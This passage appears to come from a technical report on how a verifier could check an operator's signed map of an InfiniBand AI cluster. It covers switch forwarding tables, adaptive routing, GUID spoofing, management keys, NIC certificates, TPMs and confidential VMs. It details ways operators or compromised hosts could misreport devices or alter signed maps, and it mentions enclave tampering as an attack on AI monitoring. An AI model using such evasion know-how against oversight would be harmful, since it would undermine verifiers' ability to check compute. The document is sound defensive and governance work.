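A signer must query the switches to get their current tables. Open-source OpenSM has code for this in *osm sw info rcv*, but the developers disabled it. In a comment, they explain that OpenSM cannot quietly take over an existing multicast configuration (the tables for packets with several destinations), and that collecting multicast tables can add a lot of traffic at startup. They also describe the disabled code as fully debugged, so restoring it should not be difficult. Since version 5.9.1, NVIDIA's manager has by default read the multicast tables when it starts or takes over from another manager.

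The cost of reading the ordinary tables is modest. Each entry is one byte, the number of an exit port, and its position in the table is the destination's LID. The number of blocks per switch depends on the highest LID in use:

blocks = ⌊1,072 / 64⌋ + 1 = 17

The 48 switches in the example therefore need 48 × 17 = 816 reads, which return 816 × 64 = 52,224 bytes. These reads add about 11% to the 7,200 queries of a heavy sweep.

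The total rises if the LIDs have gaps. If one device in the same cluster had LID 40,000, each table would have 626 blocks, and the manager would need 30,048 reads for 1.9 MB of mostly empty entries. Since OpenSM preserves old LIDs, a cluster that has shrunk or merged with another could plausibly have such gaps.

The manager could compare the table it wrote to each switch with the table it read back. The statement could include a hash of each table, so the verifier could see which switches had a mismatch.

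### Following a packet

The tables and link records together give the path of an ordinary packet. Suppose HCA ...0001 sends a packet to LID 900, which belongs to an HCA on port 20 of leaf switch ...a01b.

The packet first reaches leaf switch ...a001. Entry 900 is in block 14 of the switch's table, at position 4, because 14 × 64 + 4 = 900. It contains 41, and the link records show that port 41 leads to spine switch ...b005. Entry 900 in that switch's table contains 53, and port 53 leads to leaf switch ...a01b. There, entry 900 contains 20, so the packet leaves through port 20 and reaches its destination. It has crossed four links, and three switches have each looked up the same LID.

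A verifier can repeat this for every ordered pair of HCAs. The example has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 pairs, which an ordinary computer can trace quickly. If the operator claims that two groups have no route between them, every path traced from one group to the other should end at an entry with no valid exit port. The verifier would also have to check the multicast tables, since a switch uses them to send copies of a packet out of several ports.

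### Where the tables stop describing real paths

This kind of tracing assumes that a switch always uses the port in its table. With adaptive routing, a switch chooses from a group of ports, typically according to how busy they are. NVIDIA's manual lists Min Hop, a fixed-path method, as the default, but the company's release notes list a change of default in version 5.10.0 to ar_updn, an adaptive version of Up/Down routing. Up/Down routing ranks switches by their distance from the top of the tree and does not let a packet go up again once it has started down. This rule prevents deadlocks in which packets around a loop all wait for each other.

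In the example, a packet from leaf switch ...a001 to LID 900 could leave on any of the 32 links to the spines. Each spine has two links to the destination's leaf switch, so there are 64 possible paths, where the ordinary tables show one.

Adaptive routing matters when the operator claims that the switches have no route between two groups. The release notes mention separate adaptive forwarding tables and tables of port groups, and a statement making this claim would need to include these as well. The verifier would then check every port in each port group. Adaptive routing makes little difference to a claim about which devices are present, and it doesn't affect the upper limit on bandwidth between two groups because that calculation uses only the links.

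NVIDIA's manager also supports hash-based forwarding, in which the switch picks an exit port by hashing fields in the packet. This can spread traffic over several ports even when the packet does not use adaptive routing. It is off by default.

Switches can also route around a failed link without waiting for the manager, by sending messages to one another and updating their own routing. NVIDIA introduced this feature as a beta in version 5.11.0 and declared it ready for general use with ar_updn in the next release. At first, every switch in the network had to support it, but since version 5.17.0 operators can enable it on networks where some devices do not. By default, a switch keeps its list of ports to avoid for 90 minutes after the last rerouting message, so its choices can differ from the manager's tables long after the fault.

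The subnet manager's records show which paths are permitted, but not which path a particular packet took. A regulator who wanted to know how much data passed between two groups would need the traffic counters on the switches, which InfiniBand makes available through a separate performance-management service.

### Planarized fabrics

NVIDIA's newer 800 Gb/s equipment can use a "planarized" design, in which one 800 Gb/s port combines several slower ports, each belonging to its own parallel network, or plane. NVIDIA added support for planarized topologies to its subnet manager in version 5.22.11. Later releases added congestion control for individual planes, faster route calculation and support for routers between planarized subnets.

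A link record may therefore describe either a single plane or a combined port. If each port in the example had four planes, the same 2,048 connections would contain 8,192 plane links at 200 Gb/s each. A verifier who treated every plane link as a full 800 Gb/s connection would overstate the bandwidth by a factor of four. Switches are also harder to count, because one physical unit may contain a separate switch for each plane. The statement should specify whether its records describe planes or combined ports and give enough information to convert between them.

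A port can also fail partially. If one of its planes fails, the two devices stay connected at lower bandwidth, which a map showing only combined ports might miss. NVIDIA's release notes mention validity checks on "APorts", which are probably these combined ports. The results would be useful in a signed statement, because a port whose planes lead to different places would suggest either a cabling mistake or an error in the map.

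### Sweeps and stale maps

A heavy sweep is too much work to repeat constantly, so the manager normally relies on a light sweep, which OpenSM runs every 10 seconds by default. The light sweep reads SwitchInfo from each switch and checks a bit that the switch sets when any port changes state. In the example this takes 48 queries. The light sweep also retries active ports with no identified neighbour and polls any other subnet managers. From version 5.24.0, NVIDIA's manager can also request a table of port states from each switch.

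If a switch has set the bit or returns an error, OpenSM starts a heavy sweep. If nothing has changed, the light sweep ends and the old map stays in place. A switch can also trigger a heavy sweep before the next poll by sending trap 128, which reports a link state change.

On a quiet network, the manager may not have queried an HCA directly for days. A signature made after a light sweep would show only that no switch had reported a change, so the scan that follows the verifier's nonce should be a heavy sweep. An administrator can already start one by sending the manager the Unix signal HUP.

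The operator can also disable regular sweeps, or have the program configure the network once and exit. These settings determine whether the map is updated when the network changes, so the configuration hash in the statement has to cover them.

Even a correct map becomes outdated when links fail. If the manager finishes its scan at 09:00:11 and a link goes down at 09:00:12, the signed map is accurate for the period of the scan but wrong a second later. If the link recovers at 09:00:14, the switch's change bit remains set, and the next light sweep triggers a heavy one. The heavy sweep finds the link working, so the new map matches the old one, and only an event log could show the interruption.

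Changes during discovery are harder to handle, because the manager reads different parts of the network at different moments. If OpenSM reads a port as down and later receives a reply through that port's link, it leaves the link out and schedules another sweep. If a new sweep is requested during discovery, OpenSM restarts discovery before it configures anything. In a large cluster with several unstable links, this could delay a complete map, and the verifier's reply deadline would have to allow for it.

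NVIDIA has added tools for unstable links, including reports of links that go down and up in quick succession. Another optional feature lets switches report unhealthy ports so that the subnet manager can isolate them. A cable on an isolated port is still in place, and the operator could bring it back into use by changing a setting. A statement about physical connections should therefore list isolated ports and give the reason each was isolated.

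### Files and tools that export the map

Subnet managers already write much of this information to disk. The main files are:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| opensm-subnet.lst | Devices and the links between them |
| opensm.fdbs | Forwarding tables |
| opensm.mcfdbs | Multicast forwarding tables |
| guid2lid | The LIDs assigned to each GUID |
| neighbors | The GUIDs at both ends of each link (open-source OpenSM) |
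| SMDB | NVIDIA's database dump, with ports, whether the manager can reach them and, in recent versions, partition tables |

OpenSM writes its topology dump only after a heavy sweep that finishes without errors. A light sweep does not update the file, so it may be much older than the last check of the network. A signer could apply the same condition and refuse to sign if the sweep had errors. OpenSM dumps the forwarding tables only if a logging option is enabled, and that option is off by default.

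Some of these files contain secret keys, which an operator would have to remove before giving the files to an outsider. NVIDIA's SMDB includes a key for the manager's query service, and OpenSM stores the management keys of individual devices in a file called guid2mkey, in the same directory as guid2lid.

Other programs can request the map while the manager is running. The saquery command queries subnet administration, the part of the manager that answers requests from other devices. Its records cover devices, ports and partitions, but Rosenstock marks the records for links and forwarding tables as optional. In version 5.27.1, NVIDIA added a setting that blocks queries for device and port records, so this method may not work everywhere. The test program osmtest can create an inventory of devices, ports and paths and compare it with a saved one. UFM provides its own model of the network through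 a programming interface.

The diagnostic tools ibnetdiscover and ibdiagnet scan the network without relying on the manager's stored map. An auditor could run one from another server and compare the result with the signed statement. This would help catch errors in the manager's records, but the tool and the manager would both depend on responses from the same devices.

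## Checking that devices report their true identity

Because the subnet manager relies on what devices report about themselves, an honest manager can sign a false map. InfiniBand has several defences against false replies, but they protect an operator from its tenants. A verifier wants to check the operator, who controls the settings of those defences. NVIDIA's newer network cards can prove their identity with certificates. However, NVIDIA doesn't list the GUID among the facts a card certifies, so a verifier can't tell which certificate belongs to which device on the map.

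### What a device can misreport

According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, a compromised HCA could reply with another card's GUID, so the subnet manager should not rely on replies from untrusted HCAs. A compromised HCA could also report the wrong device type and appear on the map as a switch.

If one card in the example cluster reported an invented GUID, the map would still show 1,024 HCAs and 2,048 links, so a count or a bandwidth limit would stay correct. But a verifier checking for particular cards, or for devices that appear on two subnets, would match GUIDs to the wrong hardware.

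A device that reports the wrong type can change the count. Discovery stops at HCAs, so if a switch reported itself as an HCA, the map would omit everything beyond it, though those devices would also get no LIDs or routes from this subnet manager.

NVIDIA is much more confident in its blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, which describes GUIDs as "hard-coded" and spoofing as "nearly impossible". In *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking*, Schmitt, Graham and colleagues (2019) similarly considered InfiniBand addresses harder to change than the MAC addresses of Ethernet cards. Oracle found otherwise when it began renting InfiniBand clusters to customers. In *Behind the Scenes: Securing OCI InfiniBand SuperClusters*, Oracle's Nikhil Shetty writes that anyone with root access (full administrative control) to a server can change the GUIDs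 of its HCA.

The two NVIDIA statements assume different attackers. The blog post is mostly about software and tenants on a network whose adapters work as designed. Even so, it recommends a further defence against spoofed devices, which would hardly be necessary if GUIDs were fixed. The security guide allows for compromised adapters. A verifier should do the same, because an operator has root access to every server, can replace cards and firmware, and runs the manager.

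### Keys for management packets

A protected device acts on a management packet only if the packet carries the right M_Key, a 64-bit value that the manager set on the device earlier. If the key is wrong, the device drops the packet and can notify the manager.

InfiniBand's keys are access tokens and, as NVIDIA points out, have no role in cryptographic operations. An M_Key travels inside the packet, unlike a private signing key, which the signer never sends. Schmitt and colleagues note that InfiniBand was designed without packet encryption, so the key is unprotected in transit. The device checks the manager's key, but the manager gets no proof of the device's identity. So although an M_Key can stop a stranger from reconfiguring a switch, the manager cannot use it to verify that the switch's replies are true.

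The operator chooses how much the key protects:

| Protection level | Can a sender without the key read a device's settings? | Can it change them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, and the reply about a port includes the key itself | No |
| 1 | Yes, but the reply shows a zero in place of the key | No |
| 2 and 3 | No | No |

NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend level 2, at which diagnostic tools that rely on management packets stop working unless they have the correct keys. An auditor who wanted to scan the network independently would have to get those keys from the operator. Level 1 would let the auditor read everything and change nothing, but any tenant able to send management packets could read everything too.

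The manager can use one M_Key for the whole network or a different one for each port. NVIDIA's *Security Features*, a chapter of the UFM manual, says that the manager generates separate keys by hashing each port's GUID together with a secret seed from its configuration. The manager uses the GUID that the device reported, so a device that reports a false GUID receives a key derived from that false GUID.

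Each key has a lease period, 60 seconds by default in UFM. A device that receives a wrong key reports this to the manager and waits for a response until the lease period ends. If none comes, the protection lapses so that a replacement can take control if the manager has failed. An operator can set an infinite lease, but then a new manager without the old keys can't take over.

Key rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful. NVIDIA recommends new keys every 24 hours and sets a minimum interval of 10 minutes. At each rotation, the manager computes every port's key from fresh random data, the GUID and the key type. Rotation works only on devices that can hold two keys at once. The manager also logs the use of wrong keys, which could interest a verifier, but when a sender repeats the same violation, it records only some of the repeats, such as the 10th, 20th and 50th.

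Other settings determine which machines can act as the subnet manager. The operator can list the GUIDs of approved managers, and the active manager then ignores takeover requests from others. Managers can also share a secret called the SM_Key, and the current master hands over control only to a manager that has it. This secret is useful because the list relies on GUIDs. A verifier could use the same list to work out which machines might have been master and whose signatures to expect.

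The SMP firewall runs in the HCA's firmware. When it is on, it stops the server from sending or receiving management packets, so a tenant cannot pose as the subnet manager. The HCA's firmware, rather than a program on the server, then answers the manager's queries. This would help a verifier who had separate evidence of which firmware the HCA was running. NVIDIA recommends the firewall for every host that does not run a subnet manager, but an auditor's scanning host would need an exception.

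### Duplicate GUIDs and the static topology file

If two devices report the same GUID, the manager isolates them by leaving them unconfigured. It cannot tell which device is the original, so the original can lose its connection too. This check makes it unlikely that two working cards on the same map share a GUID. It does not help a verifier detect a copied GUID if the original card is on another subnet or switched off, because the manager then finds only one card with that GUID.

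The static topology file addresses the problem of deciding which device is the original. The operator writes down every expected link, and the manager compares each reply with the file during its sweeps. For the example cluster, three of the lines might look like this, with shortened GUIDs:

```
...a001, 1,  ...0001, 1,  HCA,    Active
...a001, 33, ...b001, 1,  Switch, Active
...b001, 1,  ...a001, 33, Switch, Active
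```

Each line gives a switch and port, the neighbour's GUID, port and type, and the desired state of the link. The sample file in NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API* lists a link between two switches twice, once from each end. In that format, the example cluster needs 1,024 lines for links to servers and 2,048 for links between switches, for a total of 3,072, or one line per switch port.

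If HCA ...0001 appeared on port 2 of the switch instead of port 1, the manager would find a mismatch and could isolate port 2 without affecting the device on port 1. The file catches a device that reports unexpected values, but a different card on port 1 would pass if it reported the expected GUID. NVIDIA's claim that the file can "entirely mitigate" misreported GUIDs and types is therefore too strong for a verifier's purposes. The type field also accepts "Any", which leaves the type unchecked, and every line of NVIDIA's sample file uses it.

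The file also changes what the map contains. According to NVIDIA, when static topology is on, OpenSM neither discovers links that are missing from the file nor includes them in its model. This suits an operator who wants to keep unknown devices off the network, but it is awkward for a verifier who wants a complete list, because an unlisted server could be powered on and cabled without appearing in the signed statement. The statement would therefore need a separate list of links and devices that the manager rejected or ignored. One of the possible link states is "No-discover", which suggests that the operator can tell the manager not to explore a listed link. The verifier would have to read the file itself to find out whether the operator had done this.

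UFM can report differences between the file and the live network, which might supply the missing list. But NVIDIA describes this report inconsistently. Its sample of the full report includes an added link, while elsewhere on the same page it says that new links do not appear. Anyone relying on the report would have to test it first.

A match between the file and the map is only as informative as the source of the file. UFM can generate the file from the current network or update an existing file to reflect hardware changes. A file made this way records what the devices reported at the time, so a later match shows only that their reports have not changed. If the file is missing or empty, OpenSM goes back to ordinary discovery. A verifier would learn much more from its own list, based on purchase records and an inspection, and could compare that list with the signed map without loading it into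 the manager.

### Hardening a cloud against its tenants

Oracle uses these defences together in its cloud. It added InfiniBand for its GB200 GPU clusters, where customers rent whole servers and have root access. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server must authenticate before a switch port lets it onto the cluster network. InfiniBand has no equivalent step, and the subnet manager must communicate with each HCA over the same network customers use.

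Oracle records the GUIDs of all switches and servers during tests at the factory where it assembles its racks. Its control software combines these records with the planned wiring to generate the static topology file, and the manager disables any link that does not match. The process also covers replacement hardware. The check matters because Oracle uses GUIDs to assign servers to customers' partitions, and a customer who took over someone else's GUID could otherwise end up in the wrong partition.

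Oracle also gives every switch and HCA its own M_Key and rotates the keys daily. Its subnet manager runs at the highest priority and requires an SM_Key for any handover. Before a customer receives a server, Oracle turns on the SMP firewall and locks the setting with a private key, so that root access is not enough to turn it off. The HCAs accept only signed firmware.

Much of this would not help someone verify Oracle. Oracle holds the M_Keys and the key that locks the firewall, and it maintains the GUID records. It could change any of these without breaking a rule that the network enforces. The restriction on firmware may be an exception, because Oracle cannot sign its own firmware if only the manufacturer has the signing key. Shetty does not say whose signature the cards check, but it is presumably NVIDIA's.

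The factory records could also be useful if someone other than the operator kept them. A manufacturer could record each card's GUID and sign the list before shipping the rack, which would give the verifier a reference made before the operator controlled the hardware. If a GUID changed later, the map would not match the signed list.

In 2026 NVIDIA made such hardening easier by adding three security profiles to UFM, each applying a group of settings at once. The General profile is for single-tenant clusters, and Bare Metal Cloud separates tenants with partitions. Secured Bare Metal Cloud, the strictest, adds protection for all classes of management keys, access control based on GUIDs, and limits on how many management packets a server can send. NVIDIA's description of this profile does not mention the static topology file or the SMP firewall, so an operator who wanted Oracle's level of protection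 would probably have to set those up separately.

NVIDIA also describes tenants under these profiles as "cryptographically and logically separated". That description does not fit NVIDIA's own security guide, in which the keys have no cryptographic role. The separation depends on switches and adapters checking a partition number in each packet.

A verifier could still save some work by reviewing one standard profile and approving the resulting configuration, instead of assessing every operator's settings individually. UFM can also check a network's settings and logs and give it a "Security Health Score". But the operator runs UFM and chooses the profile, so neither the profile's name nor the score is independent evidence.

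### Certificates in network cards

ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards can provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's settings, because they support SPDM, a standard protocol by which a component proves its identity and reports measurements of its firmware. ConnectX-7 is the oldest ConnectX card on NVIDIA's list of devices with this feature, so earlier cards can't provide the same evidence.

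The proof depends on a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, and each one is used to verify the next. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes six, named L1 to L6. The card's software image contains L1 to L3. NVIDIA adds L4 during manufacturing and stores it in write-protected memory. The card creates L5 and L6 each time it starts and keeps them in memory that is erased when the power goes off. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs the measurements with the private key that belongs to L6.

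NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same structure. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* describes a chain with a seventh certificate, L7, whose key does the signing.

A check of one card would go roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that monitors the server and runs separately from its main processor.
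2. The BMC passes the request to the card over MCTP, a management connection inside the server.
3. The card signs its measurements and the nonce, and the BMC returns the result with the certificate chain.
4. The verifier checks the chain back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes this arrangement for a tray of NVLink switches, and network cards should work in much the same way. The operator's BMC can withhold the evidence but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. Older firmware may not support the whole procedure. When NVIDIA introduced the feature for ConnectX-7, in firmware version 28.33.4030, the card could return its certificates but not its measurements. The published list of measurements begins with version 28.38.

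The contents differ between generations. The table draws on NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements*, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements*.

| What the card reports | ConnectX-7 | ConnectX-8 | ConnectX-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Hashes of the boot stages and the main code | Hashes of two firmware images, with version numbers | Same as ConnectX-8 |
| Firmware configuration | No separate hash | Four hashes | Four hashes |
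| Hardware configuration | One hash of security settings, without a published reference value | Two hashes, one with a reference value | Two hashes, neither with a reference value |
| Model | Vendor and device numbers, in releases after April 2025 | Vendor and device numbers | Vendor and device numbers |
| Individual chip | No identifier | An identifier inside a record about debugging | A field for a serial number or device ID inside a similar record |
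| InfiniBand GUID | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Together, these measurements can show that a card is a genuine NVIDIA product of a certain model and runs firmware that NVIDIA released. The two newer cards also report whether anyone has used special debugging firmware since the last reset, and the reference value for that field is zero. The measurements are strong evidence of how the card's management agent behaves, because the agent is part of the firmware, but they do not cover the data that the agent reads, such as a GUID in flash memory.

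One of the configuration hashes might conceivably include the GUID, but this seems unlikely for any hash with a published reference value. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* is meant for comparison with many cards, and a hash that included a GUID would differ for every card. The most likely candidate is the "instance-based" hardware hash on ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, which has no reference value. NVIDIA does not specify the inputs to this hash. Even if the GUID is one of them, a verifier would need the others to recompute the hash.

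### Connecting a certificate to a GUID and a port

The verifier therefore has two lists. In the example cluster, the BMCs provide certificates and measurements for 1,024 cards, and the subnet manager provides 1,024 GUIDs with the switch port for each. The lists have no field in common. Software on each server could match them, since it can see both the card and its GUID, but the operator controls that software.

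The totals are still worth comparing. If the map shows 1,024 HCAs and only 1,000 certified cards respond, the verifier knows that 24 cards need an explanation. Equal totals are weaker evidence, because an uncertified card on the network could be offset in the count by a certified card that is not connected to it.

NVIDIA could connect the lists by putting the GUID in the L4 certificate at the factory. The verifier would then look for each certified GUID on the map. This link would be simple and hard to alter, but a legitimate change of GUID would look like a substitution. It also would not cover cards that have already left the factory.

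Adding the current GUID to the signed measurements would handle changes better. The card's firmware would read the same stored value that its agent gives the subnet manager, and sign it along with the verifier's nonce. ConnectX-8 already reports a chip-specific identifier in its signed measurements, so the format can carry information that differs from card to card. Adding the GUID would probably require only new firmware. The verifier could rely on it because the other measurements show which firmware reported it.

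An outside party might be able to do something similar with existing cards. All three generations have spare slots for customers' certificate chains, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, has a specification for organisations that issue their own certificates for keys inside a device. An inspector could read a card's GUID, confirm which chip it belongs to, and install a certificate that names both. The certificate would record which GUID the chip had on the day of the inspection. Anyone with root access can change the GUID, so the inspector would have to repeat the check or compare the certificate with a factory record.

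All of these methods would connect the chip to a GUID, but the verifier also needs to connect the chip to a port on the map. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* indicates that the certificates travel over a management connection inside the server, while the subnet manager's queries travel over InfiniBand. A signed measurement shows that a genuine card with a certain GUID is somewhere within reach of a BMC, but not that this card answered the manager's query on port 20 of leaf switch ...a01b.

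To show that, the card would have to sign its reply to the subnet manager. The manager would send a nonce along the route to the port, and the card would return a signature over the nonce, its GUID and its port number. NVIDIA's switch trays use a type of signature called ECDSA P-384, which takes up 96 bytes. A management packet has room for 64 bytes of data, the size of one block of a forwarding table, so the signature would need two packets. With one exchange to deliver the nonce and two to collect the signature, the extra traffic for the example cluster would be

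1,024 × 3 = 3,072 exchanges

or about 43% more than the 7,200 queries of a heavy sweep. The certificates are much larger but change only when a card restarts, so they could continue to travel through the BMC.

This would require new firmware for the cards, a new type of query in the subnet manager, and identities for the switches. It would also leave some doubt about whether the cable runs to the certified card, because a valid signature shows that the card took part in the exchange, but another device might have relayed the messages. The verifier would still want evidence from the switch at the other end of the link, or an inspector who occasionally traces a cable by hand.

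## Signing on a host the operator controls

Most subnet managers run on a server or appliance where the operator has administrator rights. An administrator can use the signing key, replace the program or edit the map before signing, so a signed map can be wrong even if every device on the network reports accurately. Security chips and encrypted memory take away some of this control, but they do not show that the manager is connected to the whole cluster. An operator could still sign a correct map of only part of it.

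### What an administrator can change

SUSE's Linux guide *Configuring a Subnet Manager* (2026) estimates that an administrator needs less than 30 minutes to install OpenSM, choose a port and start the service. An administrator with the rights to do this can also read a signing key stored on the machine.

OpenSM's configuration can change while it runs. NVIDIA notes that an administrator can add a partition by editing a text file and sending OpenSM the HUP signal. A hash of the configuration taken at startup would then be out of date, so the signer should compute a new one for every statement.

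The operator could also alter the map after the manager produces it and before it is signed. A separate signing program would sign whatever OpenSM's output files contained when it read them. Passing the manager's records directly to the signer would be safer, but this requires a modified manager.

UFM processes the subnet manager's records, which can introduce errors. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Release* describes one fault that made UFM report some working links as disabled and another that produced bandwidth figures higher than the hardware could carry. An honest operator would have signed the incorrect data in both cases. A statement built directly from the subnet manager's records would avoid such errors.

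The standby manager needs the same scrutiny as the master. NVIDIA's high-availability package for UFM copies everything under one directory from the master to the standby, including logs and configuration databases, so a change to those files on the master also reaches the standby. An administrator can swap the two roles with a single command.

In 2026 NVIDIA added an option to run UFM without root access on an ordinary server, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*. This limits the damage if an outsider breaks into UFM, but the operator's administrators still have root access to the server.

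### Four ways to protect the signature

The table compares four arrangements, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What the operator still controls | Cost of updates | Cost of failover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a file | Someone with a copy of the key signed | Everything | None | Copy the key to the standby |
| Key in a TPM | A particular machine signed | What that machine signs | None | Register a key for each machine |
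| TPM with measured software | Which programs the machine had loaded | Unmeasured settings, the running programs and the network connection | New approved hashes for each release | Approve the software on both machines |
| Confidential virtual machine | An approved system started in memory that the host cannot read or alter | The network connection, and any settings the system accepts | A new approved image for each release | Keep a second virtual machine ready, with its own HCA |

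#### A key in a file

If the signing key is stored in a file, a signature shows that the signer had a copy of the key. Any administrator can copy the key to another computer, which can then sign statements without running a subnet manager.

If the key is in the directory that UFM replicates, failover is easy because the standby already has the key and can continue signing. However, the verifier cannot tell which machine signed, and anyone who steals either disk also gets the key.

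Restoring a backup can also make the machine reuse statement numbers. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features in This Version* describes a tool for UFM appliances that can restore any saved backup of the full system. Suppose an operator has sent statement 412 and then restores a backup made just after statement 400. The machine would number its next statement 401 and include the hash of statement 400. A verifier that had kept the hash of statement 412 would detect the rollback, but could not tell whether the operator was repairing a fault or rewriting the record. The operator should therefore report each restoration and continue from the last statement the verifier received.

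#### A key in a TPM

A TPM can generate a private key that cannot be exported from the chip. The manufacturer supplies a certificate that lets the verifier confirm that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Copying the disk therefore doesn't copy the key, and a former employee who has lost access to the server can no longer sign.

The chip signs whatever an authorised program sends it, and the operator decides which programs are authorised. An administrator could therefore have the chip sign a false map. The verifier would learn which machine signed the map but would have no evidence of how the machine produced it.

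A TPM can also hold a counter that only goes up, and restoring an old backup does not reset it. If the signer increases the counter for every statement and includes its value, the restored machine in the earlier example would number its statement 401 but include a counter value above 412.

The key cannot leave the chip, so the standby needs its own key. The operator would register both keys in advance, and the standby would continue the chain from the last statement, which is not secret and can be replicated. UFM's high-availability package supports more than two machines if they share a network file system, but the verifier would need a key for each one, which makes registration more of a burden.

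#### A TPM that measures the software

Measured boot adds evidence about the program. For each piece of code it loads, the machine sends a hash *h* to the TPM, which updates a register:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *h*)

H is a hash function, and ‖ is concatenation. Software cannot set the register directly, so changing or removing an earlier entry would give a different final value. The machine keeps a separate list of the hashes. To check the list, a verifier repeats the calculation and compares the result with the value in the TPM's quote.

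Boot measurements usually stop at the operating system kernel. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue measuring after that point by hashing programs and other files as the system loads them. *Trust Anchors in Software Defined Networks* (2018) applies IMA to networks in which a central controller programs the switches, much as a subnet manager does. During attestation, the verifier checks the list of measurements for the network software on each machine.

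The signer also has to connect the map to this evidence. It can hash the verifier's nonce together with the statement and give the result to the TPM in place of the nonce:

*q* = H(nonce ‖ statement)

The TPM then signs *q* and the registers together. The quote shows that some program on the measured machine supplied this statement after the nonce arrived. It does not identify the program, so the verifier also has to consider whether any other program on the list could have done so. This is difficult on an ordinary server, because administrators have legitimate reasons to use general-purpose tools. The hash of a script interpreter, for example, does not reveal what commands someone gave it.

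A hash also describes a file as it was when the machine loaded it, so the hash stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw to take over the running program. Settings appear on the list only if the measurement policy covers them, and an approved manager can still run with unsuitable settings.

Keeping the list of approved hashes current takes considerable work. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2026) lists nine UFM versions from February 2025 to February 2026, including three within two weeks. The operating system and drivers have their own updates. NVIDIA does not support installing UFM on a minimal operating system, so the operator cannot shorten the list by removing most of Linux.

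An appliance is easier to check because its supplier selects the software. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features in This Version* (2026) lists the components of one release: the operating system, UFM, the high-availability package, firmware tools, drivers and card firmware. If NVIDIA published the expected hashes for each release, every verifier could use the same set instead of calculating its own from a trusted copy.

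The setup described in NVIDIA's *UFM on Kubernetes* would be harder to measure. Kubernetes starts packaged programs on a group of servers and moves them when a server fails. UFM's main package runs beside another that saves and restores its data, while a third watches for failures. The manual tells administrators to check packages by name and version tag, but a verifier would need their hashes. The verifier would also need evidence about Kubernetes itself, because its administrators decide what runs on each server.

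Failover requires a fresh quote from the new master. During an upgrade the two machines may run different versions, and the verifier could accept both for a limited period. It should also set a minimum version, because a restored backup may contain software that was once approved but later found unsafe.

#### A confidential virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical host. Normally the host's administrator can read and change its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the host from altering it. Signing would work like this:

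1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and starts it.
2. Software inside creates a signing key in the protected memory.
3. The processor signs a report with the hash of the initial contents, the hash of the public key and the verifier's nonce.
4. The verifier checks the report against the processor maker's certificates and the hash of the approved image, a file containing the whole system.
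5. The manager scans the network and signs the map with the new key.

Researchers have used a related technique for network controllers. *TruSDN* (2017) relies on Intel's SGX enclaves, which protect part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The processor measures an enclave's code, data and memory layout when it creates the enclave, and a remote verifier can then challenge the enclave. *Trust Anchors in Software Defined Networks* uses enclaves to store network credentials and perform cryptographic operations.

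An enclave that held only the signing key would have the same weakness as a TPM, because the host could give it a false map to sign. The subnet manager therefore also has to run in the protected memory. A confidential virtual machine is convenient for this because it can run OpenSM with few changes.

The approved image must not give the operator unrestricted access. If administrators could log in as root, they could change the manager from inside despite the encrypted memory. They still need to do everyday work such as assigning customers' servers to partitions, so the image could accept a short list of commands and record each one in the signed log.

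The processor's report covers the virtual machine as it started. To measure programs loaded later, designers can add a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) cites several designs, including one that Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud.

The operator can still shut the virtual machine down, delay its messages or start it from an old disk. The operator also physically possesses the processor. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with secure enclaves among the possible attacks on AI monitoring, and call for anti-tamper techniques that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

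Running a manager this way would take some engineering. NVIDIA lists "UFM on VM (UFM with remote fabric collector)" among UFM's deprecated features. Judging by its name, that version probably reached the network through a separate collector. It would be a poor fit even if it weren't deprecated, because the collector would be outside the protected memory. Running OpenSM alone, with direct access to an HCA, looks more practical.

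A host can assign an HCA to a virtual machine, and a user in the developer forum post *SR-IOV VF Creation Inside VM After Passing ConnectX-7 PF via VFIO-PCI* reports doing this with a whole ConnectX-7 card. But administrators can then no longer move the virtual machine to another host while it runs because, as NVIDIA's *OpenShift Virtualization SR-IOV Integration* explains, the software cannot save and transfer the hardware's state.

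The operator would therefore keep a second confidential virtual machine ready on another host, with its own HCA and signing key. The standby would also need the M_Keys to control protected switches. UFM's usual file replication could expose those keys to the hosts, so the two virtual machines should check each other's attestation reports and then exchange the keys over an encrypted connection.

### How much code the verifier has to trust

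A measurement can show that a program is genuine, but not that it is free of flaws. UFM has a lot of code where flaws could occur. The contents pages of an NVIDIA appliance manual list a web interface, user accounts, telemetry, reports and at least 13 plugins, as well as the subnet manager.

On 25 August 2026, public vulnerability databases listed at least five flaws in UFM Enterprise, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged administrators to apply the available updates. The most serious flaw is in the part of the web interface that controls user permissions. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), it could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It is unclear whether the attacker would need an account, because the description refers to an authenticated user but the score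 is based on an attacker with no privileges.

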